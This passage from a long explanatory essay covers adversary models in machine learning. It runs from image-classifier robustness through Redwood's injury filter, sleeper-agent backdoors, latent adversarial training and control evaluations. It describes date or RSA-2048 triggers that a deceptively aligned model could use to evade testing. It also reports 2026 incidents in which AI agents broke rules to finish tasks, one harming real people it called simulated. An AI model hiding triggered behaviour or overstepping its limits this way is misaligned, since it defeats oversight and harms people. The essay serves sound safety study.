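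Mary Phuong suggested dividing these reasons more simply, into reasons to *believe* that things will go badly and reasons only to work on the cases where they do. A researcher who assumes a hostile model for the sake of generality isn't claiming that models are hostile, so evidence that they are friendly doesn't refute the research.

### When two of the reasons conflict

Suppose one training run in five would produce a misaligned model, and the developers can carry out only one of two projects. The first improves training so that only one run in fifty produces a misaligned model. The second leaves training as it is but closes nine of the ten routes by which a misaligned model could copy itself to an outside computer.

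Someone who thinks of training as an opponent would reject the first project, because misaligned models would still be possible and an opponent would find one. But if the worry is only that training samples at random from a set with too many misaligned models, the project is excellent, since it cuts the risk from 20% to 2%.

The second project has the opposite problem. If a misaligned model picked its route at random and tried only once, closing nine of the ten would also cut the risk of an escape from 20% to 2%. A capable model that wanted to get out would look for the route that was still open, and the risk would stay close to 20%. (It would be lower if the model might fail to find that route.)

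If these numbers are right, the developers should choose the first project. They should judge training by how often it goes wrong, and barriers against a misaligned model by whether any gap remains. Shlegeris draws the same distinction and admits confusing the two until the day before writing about them.

The choice also depends on how the developers measured the one-in-fifty failure rate. If they trained the model against a detector of bad behaviour and then used the same detector to count failures, the model may have learned to avoid the detector. MIRI warns that rejecting models with dangerous-looking thoughts can hide those thoughts. Training would then be optimising against the detector, and the first reason for assuming the worst would apply to training after all. A detector that played no part in training would give a more trustworthy figure.

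### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. Researchers could measure how often a given training method produces a misaligned model, whether capable models look for ways around restrictions in ordinary work, and how much training it takes before a model learns to fool its judge. Once people agree on those facts, whether to call gradient descent an "adversary" is mostly a question of words. Assuming the worst for the sake of generality is a research strategy, to be judged by its results.

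Critics of the security comparison have long complained that they see little evidence. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, an older forum comment, points out that security researchers get credit for a flaw only when they can demonstrate it. The commenter knew of only two kinds of predicted alignment failure that anyone had demonstrated, both in toy systems. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complained that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

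The experiments MIRI cited in 2025 gave only a partial answer. In one, Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions, and it kept them secret during evaluations. That shows that a model can hide something from its testers, but the researchers had given it the secret themselves.

The incidents that came to light in 2026 are stronger evidence, because nobody had planted the behaviour. In both the Hugging Face break-in and the case of the uploaded citation, OpenAI's models couldn't complete the task as set and looked for another way, much as the third premise of Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The incidents also weaken Pope's observation about ChatGPT, because they show that an agent with a difficult task sometimes steers towards breaking its rules, even if an assistant in a conversation doesn't.

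These cases are consistent with Pope's account of training. Pope would also expect more cheating if developers had rewarded agents for finishing tasks and failed to notice when they cheated, and this explanation doesn't require gradient descent to be an opponent. The cases also look more like misdirected effort than a plot, because the agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them and the evidence doesn't show a hidden goal that lasted from one task to the next. Mythos 5's actions against real people are harder to classify, because the model stated that those people were simulated. If the investigators are right about motivated reasoning, pressure to complete the task may have distorted the model's judgement of what was real, and optimisation would then have found a flaw in the model itself.

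Incidents can't show how often any of this happens. A handful of cases among millions of tasks would be a far lower rate than a handful among hundreds, and the count would miss a model that was good at hiding its behaviour.

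## What did machine learning gain from defining an attacker for image classifiers?

An image classifier is a model that gives each picture a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had got right by changing the picture so slightly that it looked the same to a person. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Over the next few years they settled on a precise description of the attacker who makes them, which is the closest thing machine learning has to a cryptographic adversary model.

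### The small-perturbation attacker

The attacker receives a picture x with correct label y and may add a change δ to it before the classifier sees it. The size of δ can be at most a fixed limit, ε (epsilon). The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the altered picture, x + δ.

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule used to measure it. Under the maximum norm, the size is the largest change to any single colour value, so a common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the picture by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the Euclidean norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

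The definition of an attacker for image classifiers covers all four parts of an adversary model. The attacker's goal is to make the classifier give a wrong label. Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows every parameter in the network, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. The budget limits how much the attacker can change each picture, and some versions also limit computation. The success rate is the share of test pictures for which some allowed change produces a wrong label. It therefore assumes the worst allowed change to each picture but averages over pictures, and researchers don't expect it to be negligible.

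### Training against the attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attacker into a training objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's internal numbers, L for the loss (a score for how wrong an answer is), and E for the average over pictures and their labels. For each picture, the attacker picks the allowed δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The developers pick the θ that keeps the average of those worst losses small. Adversarial training approximates this by repeatedly finding a harmful change to a picture and training the network on the changed picture.

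If the loss is small for every allowed change to an image, no allowed attack works. But finding the worst change is NP-hard in general, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for a harmful one. This method computes which small adjustment to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the image back into the allowed range if the step went outside it, and repeats.

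This search could get stuck on a mediocre attack. To check, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only this kind of gradient information would do much better. They compared this restriction to cryptography's polynomial-time limit on attackers, but it is much narrower because it allows only one family of search methods rather than every efficient program. The evidence that nothing in that family does much better is experimental.

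Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network still correctly labelled more than 89% of the pictures in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 other defences that Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed were weaker than reported. These defences made harmful changes to an image hard to find with standard search methods but did not rule them out.

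That resembles the old cycle of ciphers and patches, but the written rules made mistakes easier to catch. For instance, a defence should never do better against an attacker who knows the network's internals than against one who doesn't, because the better-informed attacker can always copy the other. If a paper reports otherwise, the defence wasn't tested properly. The rules also made results comparable. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024, all tested at the 8/255 budget with the same four attacks.

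### Randomized smoothing

A failed attack still doesn't prove that no attack exists. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave a way to prove that no attack on an individual picture exists within a given budget, which limits the Euclidean norm of the change. On their scale, a budget of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

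Their method wraps an ordinary classifier in a vote. It makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the top label wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the inverse normal function, the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius R is therefore about 1.16.

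The proof considers the worst possible underlying classifier. When the attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and for a small shift the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Among all classifiers that give the top label to 99% of the old cloud, the one that loses the most votes divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's direction. In the example, the boundary is 1.16 away from the original picture. A shift of 0.5 cuts the top label's share from 99% to about 91%, and a shift of 1.16 cuts it to 50%, where the vote could change. No other classifier with the same 99% can do worse, so the guarantee holds whatever the network computes. The radius is also the largest provable from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond it.

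This proof needs no hardness assumption and does not limit the attacker's computing power, so in those respects it is closer to Shannon's perfect secrecy than to Goldwasser and Micali's definition. But it guarantees far less protection. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of test pictures at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67% for the classifier behind the 49% figure and only 44% for the one behind the 12% figure.

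Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. If the vote is too close, the classifier abstains, and an attacker just inside the radius may be able to make it abstain often.

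### Certified robustness in 2026

Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 runs of the network per picture to reach 56% certified accuracy on ImageNet, at a radius of only 0.14. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that methods using diffusion models, a kind of image generator, still had the best certified accuracy in its comparison, but the most accurate of them took 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

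An approach that needs less computation is to build the network so that its output can't change faster than a known rate as the picture changes. Dividing the winning label's lead by that rate gives a certified radius, with no sampling and no chance of a false certificate. Such networks used to be small, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one up to two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in *LipNeXt*. It reached 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 reached 22.4%, still well below what smoothing achieved in 2019.

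Zargarbashi and colleagues propose relaxing the guarantee instead. They tune a quick test on a sample of ordinary pictures so that, on average, at most 5% of pictures whose labels an attacker has flipped will pass it. Certifying a picture takes one run, or 51 including the runs that choose its label. This could suit a company whose inputs mostly come from honest users. But the 5% is an average over pictures drawn from the usual source, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose which picture to start from.

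Some of the reported progress may also be luck. Two networks trained the same way from different random seeds can differ greatly in certified robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared the spread between seeds with the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers and found that the spread was bigger than nearly all of these improvements.

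### Attackers who ignore the budget

Gilmer and colleagues' more basic complaint was that hardly any real attacker has to keep the changes small. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, and the viewers won't mind if the picture is cropped or has a border. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker needed changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing case.

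The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but for most pictures the change is large under any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed for. When they changed only the background, by any amount, and left each digit readable, the network failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, fooling the network within six tries half the time.

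If a classifier makes mistakes on unaltered pictures, an attacker can submit such pictures until it misclassifies one. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. The smoothed classifier with 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 gets a third of them wrong, so this attacker would need about three tries on average.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed about how to count such errors. He cared less about the number of errors than about whether an attacker could easily find and repeat one, and he thought developers should consider how often they expect to be attacked. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it depends on describing the attacker correctly.

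Removing the budget doesn't work either, because no classifier that must always answer can withstand an attacker who may submit anything. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons. Some inputs are so unlike the training data that the data doesn't determine their labels. Also, an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, which pushes the error rate to 100%.

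### Letting the classifier abstain

Shafi Goldwasser, whose work with Micali began this way of defining security, and her co-authors got around the problem by letting the classifier decline to answer. Their game runs as follows:

1. The learner trains a classifier on n labelled examples.
2. The attacker takes n ordinary test examples and replaces as many as desired with anything at all. The attacker knows the classifier, the correct labelling rule and the learner's program.
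3. The learner looks at the whole batch, without labels, and decides which examples to answer.

A learner that refused every example would never be wrong, so the score measures both the share of the batch that the learner answers incorrectly and the share of the original test examples, before any tampering, that it would refuse.

The Rejectron algorithm looks for a rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test examples. It refuses to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule is left. If the classifier were still making many mistakes at that point, the correct rule would be another such rule, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron rarely refuses honest test examples because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never refuses.

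With high probability, both error rates stay below about

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n),

plus a small term that depends on the confidence required. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the possible rules are. It is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the correct rule is to say "yes" to numbers in some unknown interval, for which d = 2. With 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, both rates stay below 7.7% with 99% confidence, whatever the attacker submits.

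The bound requires far more data for flexible rules. If d is one million, lowering the bound to 10% would take about 6.7 billion labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the square-root dependence on d/n.

The method also needs a batch of test inputs, though a company could run it at the end of each day and review the inputs it flagged. It assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same and belongs to a known class of rules. Under these conditions, the attacker model no longer has to limit how much an input can be changed, because the learner can decline to label it.

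### Language models

For an image classifier, the attacker's budget limits the input, and the correct label determines whether the attack succeeded. Two position papers argue that researchers studying attacks on language models have lost both this limit and this test of success: *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025).

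Almost any text might lead a model to produce something harmful, so researchers usually let the attacker submit any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. A limit on how many words the attacker may change would be easy to define, but it would ignore meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence. It would also be irrelevant to an attacker who wants a recipe for a nerve agent and has no harmless request to modify.

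Failure is just as hard to define. A model might agree to explain how to build a bomb and then give instructions that wouldn't work. Raters may disagree about whether that counts as a failure, and most couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. A model that repeats a harmful passage pasted in by the user produces harmful text but reveals nothing new. Schwinn and colleagues add that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never tried to prevent it. A low score may then reflect a design choice and have little to do with attacks.

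Researchers often ask another language model to judge the outputs. Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. An attack might fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that used the same judge to filter its own outputs would get a perfect score by definition.

Language-model researchers have also lost a check on their tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always beat a classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence survives, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2025 that even unrestricted attacks on language models often failed without much human effort. A defence could therefore survive because the attacks were weak, and the usual check wouldn't reveal it.

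Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the problems have become messier because the field is finally studying real attacks. Others think that stopping harmful outputs may be simpler in principle than protecting a classifier, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, while a classifier has to give every label in the right context. That would help if someone could specify the behaviour to avoid, which no one has yet done.

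Both papers recommend working on smaller problems with measurable answers, and Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing for one kind of harm at a time. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve carefully defined problems have little hope of solving vague ones. But solving a well-defined problem may not help with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues intended the small-perturbation attacker as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to more realistic attackers, but by 2018 the best solutions didn't seem to carry over.

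## What happened when worst-case training was tried on a language model?

The researchers working on image classifiers limited their attacker to small changes. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a harder target, a model that never behaves catastrophically on any input.

### Average case and worst case

Developers usually train a model to do well on average, on inputs like those in its training data. That works when mistakes do little harm. A translation program that garbles one sentence in a thousand is still useful. But a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails, and a model that does well on average can still fail very rarely, or only in situations absent from training.

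Christiano thought developers might be able to rule out malign failures even in the worst case. In a malign failure, the model stays competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. He didn't hope to prevent every mistake. A model may also simply act erratically in an unfamiliar situation, and he called such failures benign, although they can do harm.

One of Christiano's proposals was adversarial training. Developers would train a second model, the adversary, to search for inputs that make the first model behave catastrophically, and would penalise the first model for each one. This is the min-max objective used in image classification, except that the attacker's changes are not limited and the failure is catastrophic behaviour instead of a wrong label. If the adversary eventually finds no such inputs, the developers can hope that none remain.

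The obvious weakness is that the adversary may miss some failures. Christiano imagined that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A day-long search would then find 16 failures, and a year-long one only 24. The world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so the model would eventually meet a situation the search had missed.

### A trigger that no search can find

Christiano also gave an example, which he called silly, where even a very clever adversary is bound to fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and is the product of two primes that nobody had published. Suppose a model checks every input for those primes, behaving badly if it finds them and perfectly otherwise.

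The model's check takes one multiplication, but an adversary has to factor RSA-2048 to write an input that sets off the bad behaviour, even if they know exactly how the model works. If an efficient search could find such triggers for any number of this kind, anyone could factor these numbers efficiently by building the model, running the search on it and reading the factors off the result. So no such search exists if factoring is hard.

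Cryptographers use the same kind of reduction, but here it protects the bad behaviour from the people looking for it. Training would end without finding any failures, and the model would misbehave once someone published the factors and they appeared in its input.

The example matters because many other conditions are also easier to check than to fake, though nobody expects gradient descent to produce this particular model. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger points out that a model trained on a lot of web text might use the date as its condition. A deceptively aligned model could wait for signs that its training is over, and to trigger it, testers would have to write inputs that convincingly appear to come from the future.

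Some triggers of this kind are poor examples because they would almost never occur in practice. AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the transcript of a 2022 podcast interview, quotes a case where the model misbehaves if a standard hash of its input begins with 80 zero bits. This is meant to be too rare for testers to find by brute force but common enough to come up in large-scale use. Only about one input in 2^80 qualifies, so at a billion inputs a day, the first would take around three trillion years to arrive. Testers who understood the trigger could also try candidates on their own computers much faster than users would supply them. A trigger that depends on the factors of RSA-2048 avoids this problem because the factors would need to be published only once.

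### Relaxed adversarial training

In response, Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description.

The descriptions need limits. If the adversary could propose "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", no model could pass, however safe it was. Christiano wanted a set of descriptions for which a good model can easily behave well every time, and in which the adversary can easily find a failure if one exists.

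Hubinger replaced this restriction with an estimate of probability. The adversary looks for the description that makes this product as large as possible:

P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that it arises).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the factors become public while the model is in use, and the overseer is 95% sure that the model would then misbehave. The product is 9.5%, so training penalises the model heavily. "An input that makes the model want to kill everyone" brings no penalty for a safe model, because such an input is very unlikely to turn up.

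"Unacceptable" here doesn't include honest mistakes or failing to do anything useful. Hubinger relies on a definition that is strict enough to prevent disaster without making the model's main task much harder.

The difficulty has now moved to the overseer, which must estimate how the model would behave on an input that nobody can construct, so it can't run the model and watch. It would need tools for reading the model's internals, and these would have to work even on a model that was trying to deceive them. Hubinger also wanted the overseer to be a strengthened version of the model itself, helped by humans, so a misaligned model might oversee its own training. One suggested remedy is for an older version, which the developers already trust, to check the newer one. There is also some reason for hope, because the overseer only has to consider triggers that the model can recognise, and a stronger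 version of the model should be able to recognise them too.

Hubinger treats random failure as a separate problem. Suppose a model gets through m training steps without a failure and then takes n steps in use, with the same unknown chance of failing at every step. If all values of that chance seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of at least one failure in use is

n / (m + n + 1).

After a million clean training steps, the chance of at least one failure in ten million steps of use would be 91%. To keep the chance near 1%, the developers would have to stop after about 10,000 steps of use. A deceptive model could exploit this by failing at random, rarely enough to survive training. At the best failure rate for this strategy, it would get through the million training steps and then fail in use about 72% of the time.

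The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a similar objection to every method that works by finding bad inputs. There may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so the center studies ways to estimate the probability of a rare disaster instead.

### Redwood's injury filter

At Christiano's suggestion, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried the ordinary version of adversarial training on a language model. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the lab's attempt to build a system that continues a story without ever having a character get injured.

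The system reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a new injury to a person or animal, or reveal that an existing one is worse than it seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts, including illness and death. Redwood chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because contractors without special training could recognise them, although no simple program could.

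One model, the generator, produced sentences. A much smaller model, the classifier, gave each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to contain an injury. The system rejected any sentence that scored above a threshold and sampled another from the generator, up to 100 times. Redwood trained only the classifier adversarially.

The first version learned from about 166,000 labelled snippets, each made up of a prompt and its continuation. Redwood then attacked it in three rounds, and after each round trained a new classifier that included the successful attacks:

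1. Contractors wrote their own snippets. A snippet counted if it described an injury and scored below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets. Redwood kept the paraphrases that fooled the classifier and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a software tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered replacements, sorted by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

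Each new classifier was trained on the same total number of snippets, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data and not the amount.

Redwood relied on people to judge whether an altered sentence still described an injury, because no program could do this reliably. A program that could would have been a better classifier than the one under attack. But the two people who labelled each snippet disagreed on 0.4% of random snippets and 10% of adversarial ones, because many of the adversarial snippets were deliberately borderline.

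### The threshold and the failure rate

A filter that rejects everything never lets an injury through, so Redwood also had to measure the quality of the stories. Contractors compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one and picked the better of the two. If filtering did no harm, the filtered sentence would win half the time. Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which it could still be confident that filtered sentences won at least 48% of comparisons.

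That threshold was very low, about 0.002. The system threw away 50 to 60% of the generator's proposed sentences, including about a quarter of the harmless ones, and readers hardly noticed. A story can continue in many ways, so there is usually another good sentence. Ziegler, the project's leader, said on AXRP that this would probably be harder in a task with fewer acceptable answers.

Redwood then tested the classifiers on 100,033 random snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier and the final one, after all three rounds of adversarial training, each missed two of the injuries.

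Redwood estimated that the complete system produced about 3.0 injuries per 100,000 sentences with the original classifier and 2.2 with the final one. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals ran from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6. Without a filter, about 2,400 sentences in 100,000 contained an injury. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary classifier with a strict threshold, before any adversarial training.

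This is roughly what one would expect, since the adversarial snippets were unlike random ones. It also shows how hard it is to compare very reliable systems by sampling. Redwood had people label each of the 100,000 snippets twice, and its best classifier missed only one fewer than its worst, two rather than three.

### Twice as long to find a failure

Adversarial training did help against deliberate attacks. Each day, Redwood randomly assigned contractors a classifier to attack, without telling them which, and recorded how long they took to find an injury that got past it. With the rewriting tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the second figure could be anywhere from 31 to 67.

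The final classifier also caught most of the attacks designed for earlier versions. Attacks that worked on the final classifier usually worked on the earlier versions too, which suggests that training removed old faults without adding many new ones.

The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst of ten attacks on the original classifier, a character pointed out that someone's injured hand was their only one, while the worst of ten on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. One researcher rated the attacks' severity without knowing which classifier each had targeted.

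But the contractors had not found the worst possible attacks. After about an hour with the same tool, a Redwood researcher fooled the final classifier with a snippet in which a man's heart explodes and he dies at once. The classifier had learned to resist the kinds of attack that contractors tended to find, and the researcher had looked for a different kind.

On the AXRP podcast, Ziegler explained why the project used two measures. A deceptively aligned model might misbehave only after a clear sign that it was no longer in training, and the contractors' attacks were a rough stand-in for such unusual inputs. Or it might fail at random, very rarely, which the test on random snippets was meant to approximate. Adversarial training improved the results against the contractors' attacks but had no detectable effect on the results for random snippets.

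### Redwood's second thoughts

In September 2022, Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of Redwood's first announcement "too positive" and said that the project had fallen well short of its aim, a system that never described an injury as far as Redwood could tell. Random samples still contained failures, and some of the failures that attackers found were still blatant. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, took about 40 minutes to write a completion that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of describing an injury.

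Ziegler blamed several choices. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. This left the classifier with few blatant ones to learn from. Redwood had also updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat the same few tricks. The classifier was also small. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks, most of which contained injuries.

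Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. A classifier that is more likely to flag any snippet resembling a contractor's rewrite will do better against contractors but may be no safer on other inputs.

Another problem with the task was that the classifier could fail just by not understanding a sentence, and a bigger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. Ziegler wanted future experiments to use failures that require skill, because the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre, require a lot of skill. Such failures should be easy for a model to avoid, since it only has to refrain from causing them.

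Quintin Pope, whose later objections to Yudkowsky are described above, replied that GPT-3 classified the exploding-eyes snippet as violent if it went through the text step by step. Thomas answered that this was unsurprising, because the attack had been built against a different model, and that what mattered was how easily someone could find a failure in GPT-3 by attacking GPT-3 itself. Cryptographers would agree, since under Kerckhoffs's principle the attacker can study the system in actual use. Pope accepted that such an attack would be interesting to try, but still thought the result notable, because GPT-3 got the same snippet wrong when it answered directly.

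### What is a doubling worth?

One reader of the first announcement asked whether the project had worked at all. The reader had hoped for a classifier that nobody could beat without help, but saw only a doubling of the effort needed to beat it. Several doublings might add up to a real guarantee, but the first was probably the easiest. Redwood replied that it had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that a few thousand tool-assisted examples were not many for such a small model to learn from.

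A cryptographer can double the work of a brute-force attack by adding one bit to the key. Adding twenty bits multiplies the work by about a million and barely affects honest users. Redwood doubled the time a contractor needed to find a failure once, to 26 minutes, using nearly 19,000 adversarial examples. Twenty more doublings would have raised that to about 52 years of non-stop work for one contractor, or under three weeks for a thousand, but nobody knows how much effort even the next doubling would have taken.

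Redwood's 26 minutes is an upper limit on the difficulty of an attack, because somebody carried one out in that time and a better attacker could be faster. A cryptographic reduction gives a lower limit that holds for every attacker, as long as the hardness assumption is true. Hiring more contractors or giving them more time could reduce Redwood's upper limit but couldn't establish a lower one.

The experiment specified most of an adversary model. The attacker's goal was to write an injury that scored below the threshold, with access to the score and the tool, and the resource was working time. The experiment did not set a success rate that would count as a break, and Redwood could not say what any other attacker would achieve, but the measurement was useful for comparing classifiers. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier cost about $8 with the tool, compared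 with about $10,000 by labelling random samples, so a developer who wants to find faults before release has good reason to attack the model.

### Attacks on a model's internal state

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoor triggers in language models. One trigger was a sign that the year was 2024, much like the date Hubinger had worried about five years earlier. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the unsafe behaviour.

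Other researchers tried a simple form of relaxed adversarial training called latent adversarial training. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces a word. The attacker changes these numbers partway through, without changing the text, and the developers train the model to behave well despite the change. If a trigger works by switching on some internal pattern, the attacker may be able to switch on that pattern without knowing the trigger. The search is also easier, because gradient descent can adjust numbers smoothly, whereas a word can only be swapped for another word.

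In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared latent adversarial training with training against input attacks on several tasks, including Redwood's injury data. Latent training was clearly better for image classifiers, but its advantage on the injury data was only about 1% when tested against Redwood's human-written attacks. With a text generator, it was better at removing planted triggers when one dataset was used and worse with another, although the triggers were the same. In some settings, both kinds of training entrenched a trigger.

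The attacker in these experiments again has a budget, which limits how much it can change the activations. Casper and colleagues found the size of such a change hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. If the budget is too small, the attacker may miss real failures. If it is too large, training may penalise the model for internal states that no text could produce. This is another form of Christiano's problem of choosing the right pseudo-inputs.

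In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues had more success by telling the attacker which bad behaviour to aim for. One common attack supplies the opening words of a harmful reply and lets the model carry on. On a version of Meta's Llama 3, this attack succeeded 49% of the time before any extra training, 14% after ordinary training to refuse, and 7% when that training also included attacks on the model's internal state. In tests on Llama 2, models trained this way resisted attacks about as well as or better than those trained with a rival method that searches for attacks in actual text, and the training took over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

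Sheshadri and colleagues also removed planted backdoors without knowing the triggers, and suggested that they had a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. This improves on adversarial training that needs to find the trigger first. But they still had a rough idea of the bad behaviour they wanted to remove, and developers who suspect deceptive alignment may not know what to look for. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the researchers manually found some prompts that still got past their defence against harmful requests.

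By 2026 the best-protected models were much harder to break than Redwood's classifier. In July, testers attacked the safeguards of four leading models in the same way. They broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each but failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Developers can combine training with separate filters and monitoring, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Like Redwood's minutes, the price of a successful attack is only an upper limit on how hard a model is to break, and the next attacker may lower it. All these attackers were also trying to get something out of the model that they could ask for, so their tests would have missed a model that misbehaves only when it is given the factors of RSA-2048.

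## What does a test assume when a red team chooses the model's behaviour?

Testers could search for years without finding the input that makes a model misbehave. They can skip the search by assuming the model has already received that input and asking how much harm it could then do. In a control evaluation, developers first finalize their safeguards, which are all the measures around the model meant to limit harm. A red team then chooses the policy the model will follow, and the developers judge the safeguards by the worst result.

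Shah and colleagues describe this as an extension of testing for misuse. A red team that plays a malicious user searches for inputs that get past the safeguards. In a control evaluation, the red team can also retrain or instruct the model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for harm. This red team doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 to trigger misbehaviour, because it can choose a policy that misbehaves without them.

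A control evaluation can't show whether the model would misbehave if left alone. *Our priority research areas*, a list of work that the UK's AI Security Institute wants to fund, distinguishes between preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and building systems that don't attempt them. A control evaluation tests only prevention. An aligned model and a deceptively aligned one with the same abilities should get the same score, because the red team has replaced whatever policy each would have followed.

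### Who moves first

The red team studies the finished safeguards before it chooses a policy, as Kerckhoffs's principle would require. If it had to choose first and show its choice, the developers could build safeguards against that one policy.

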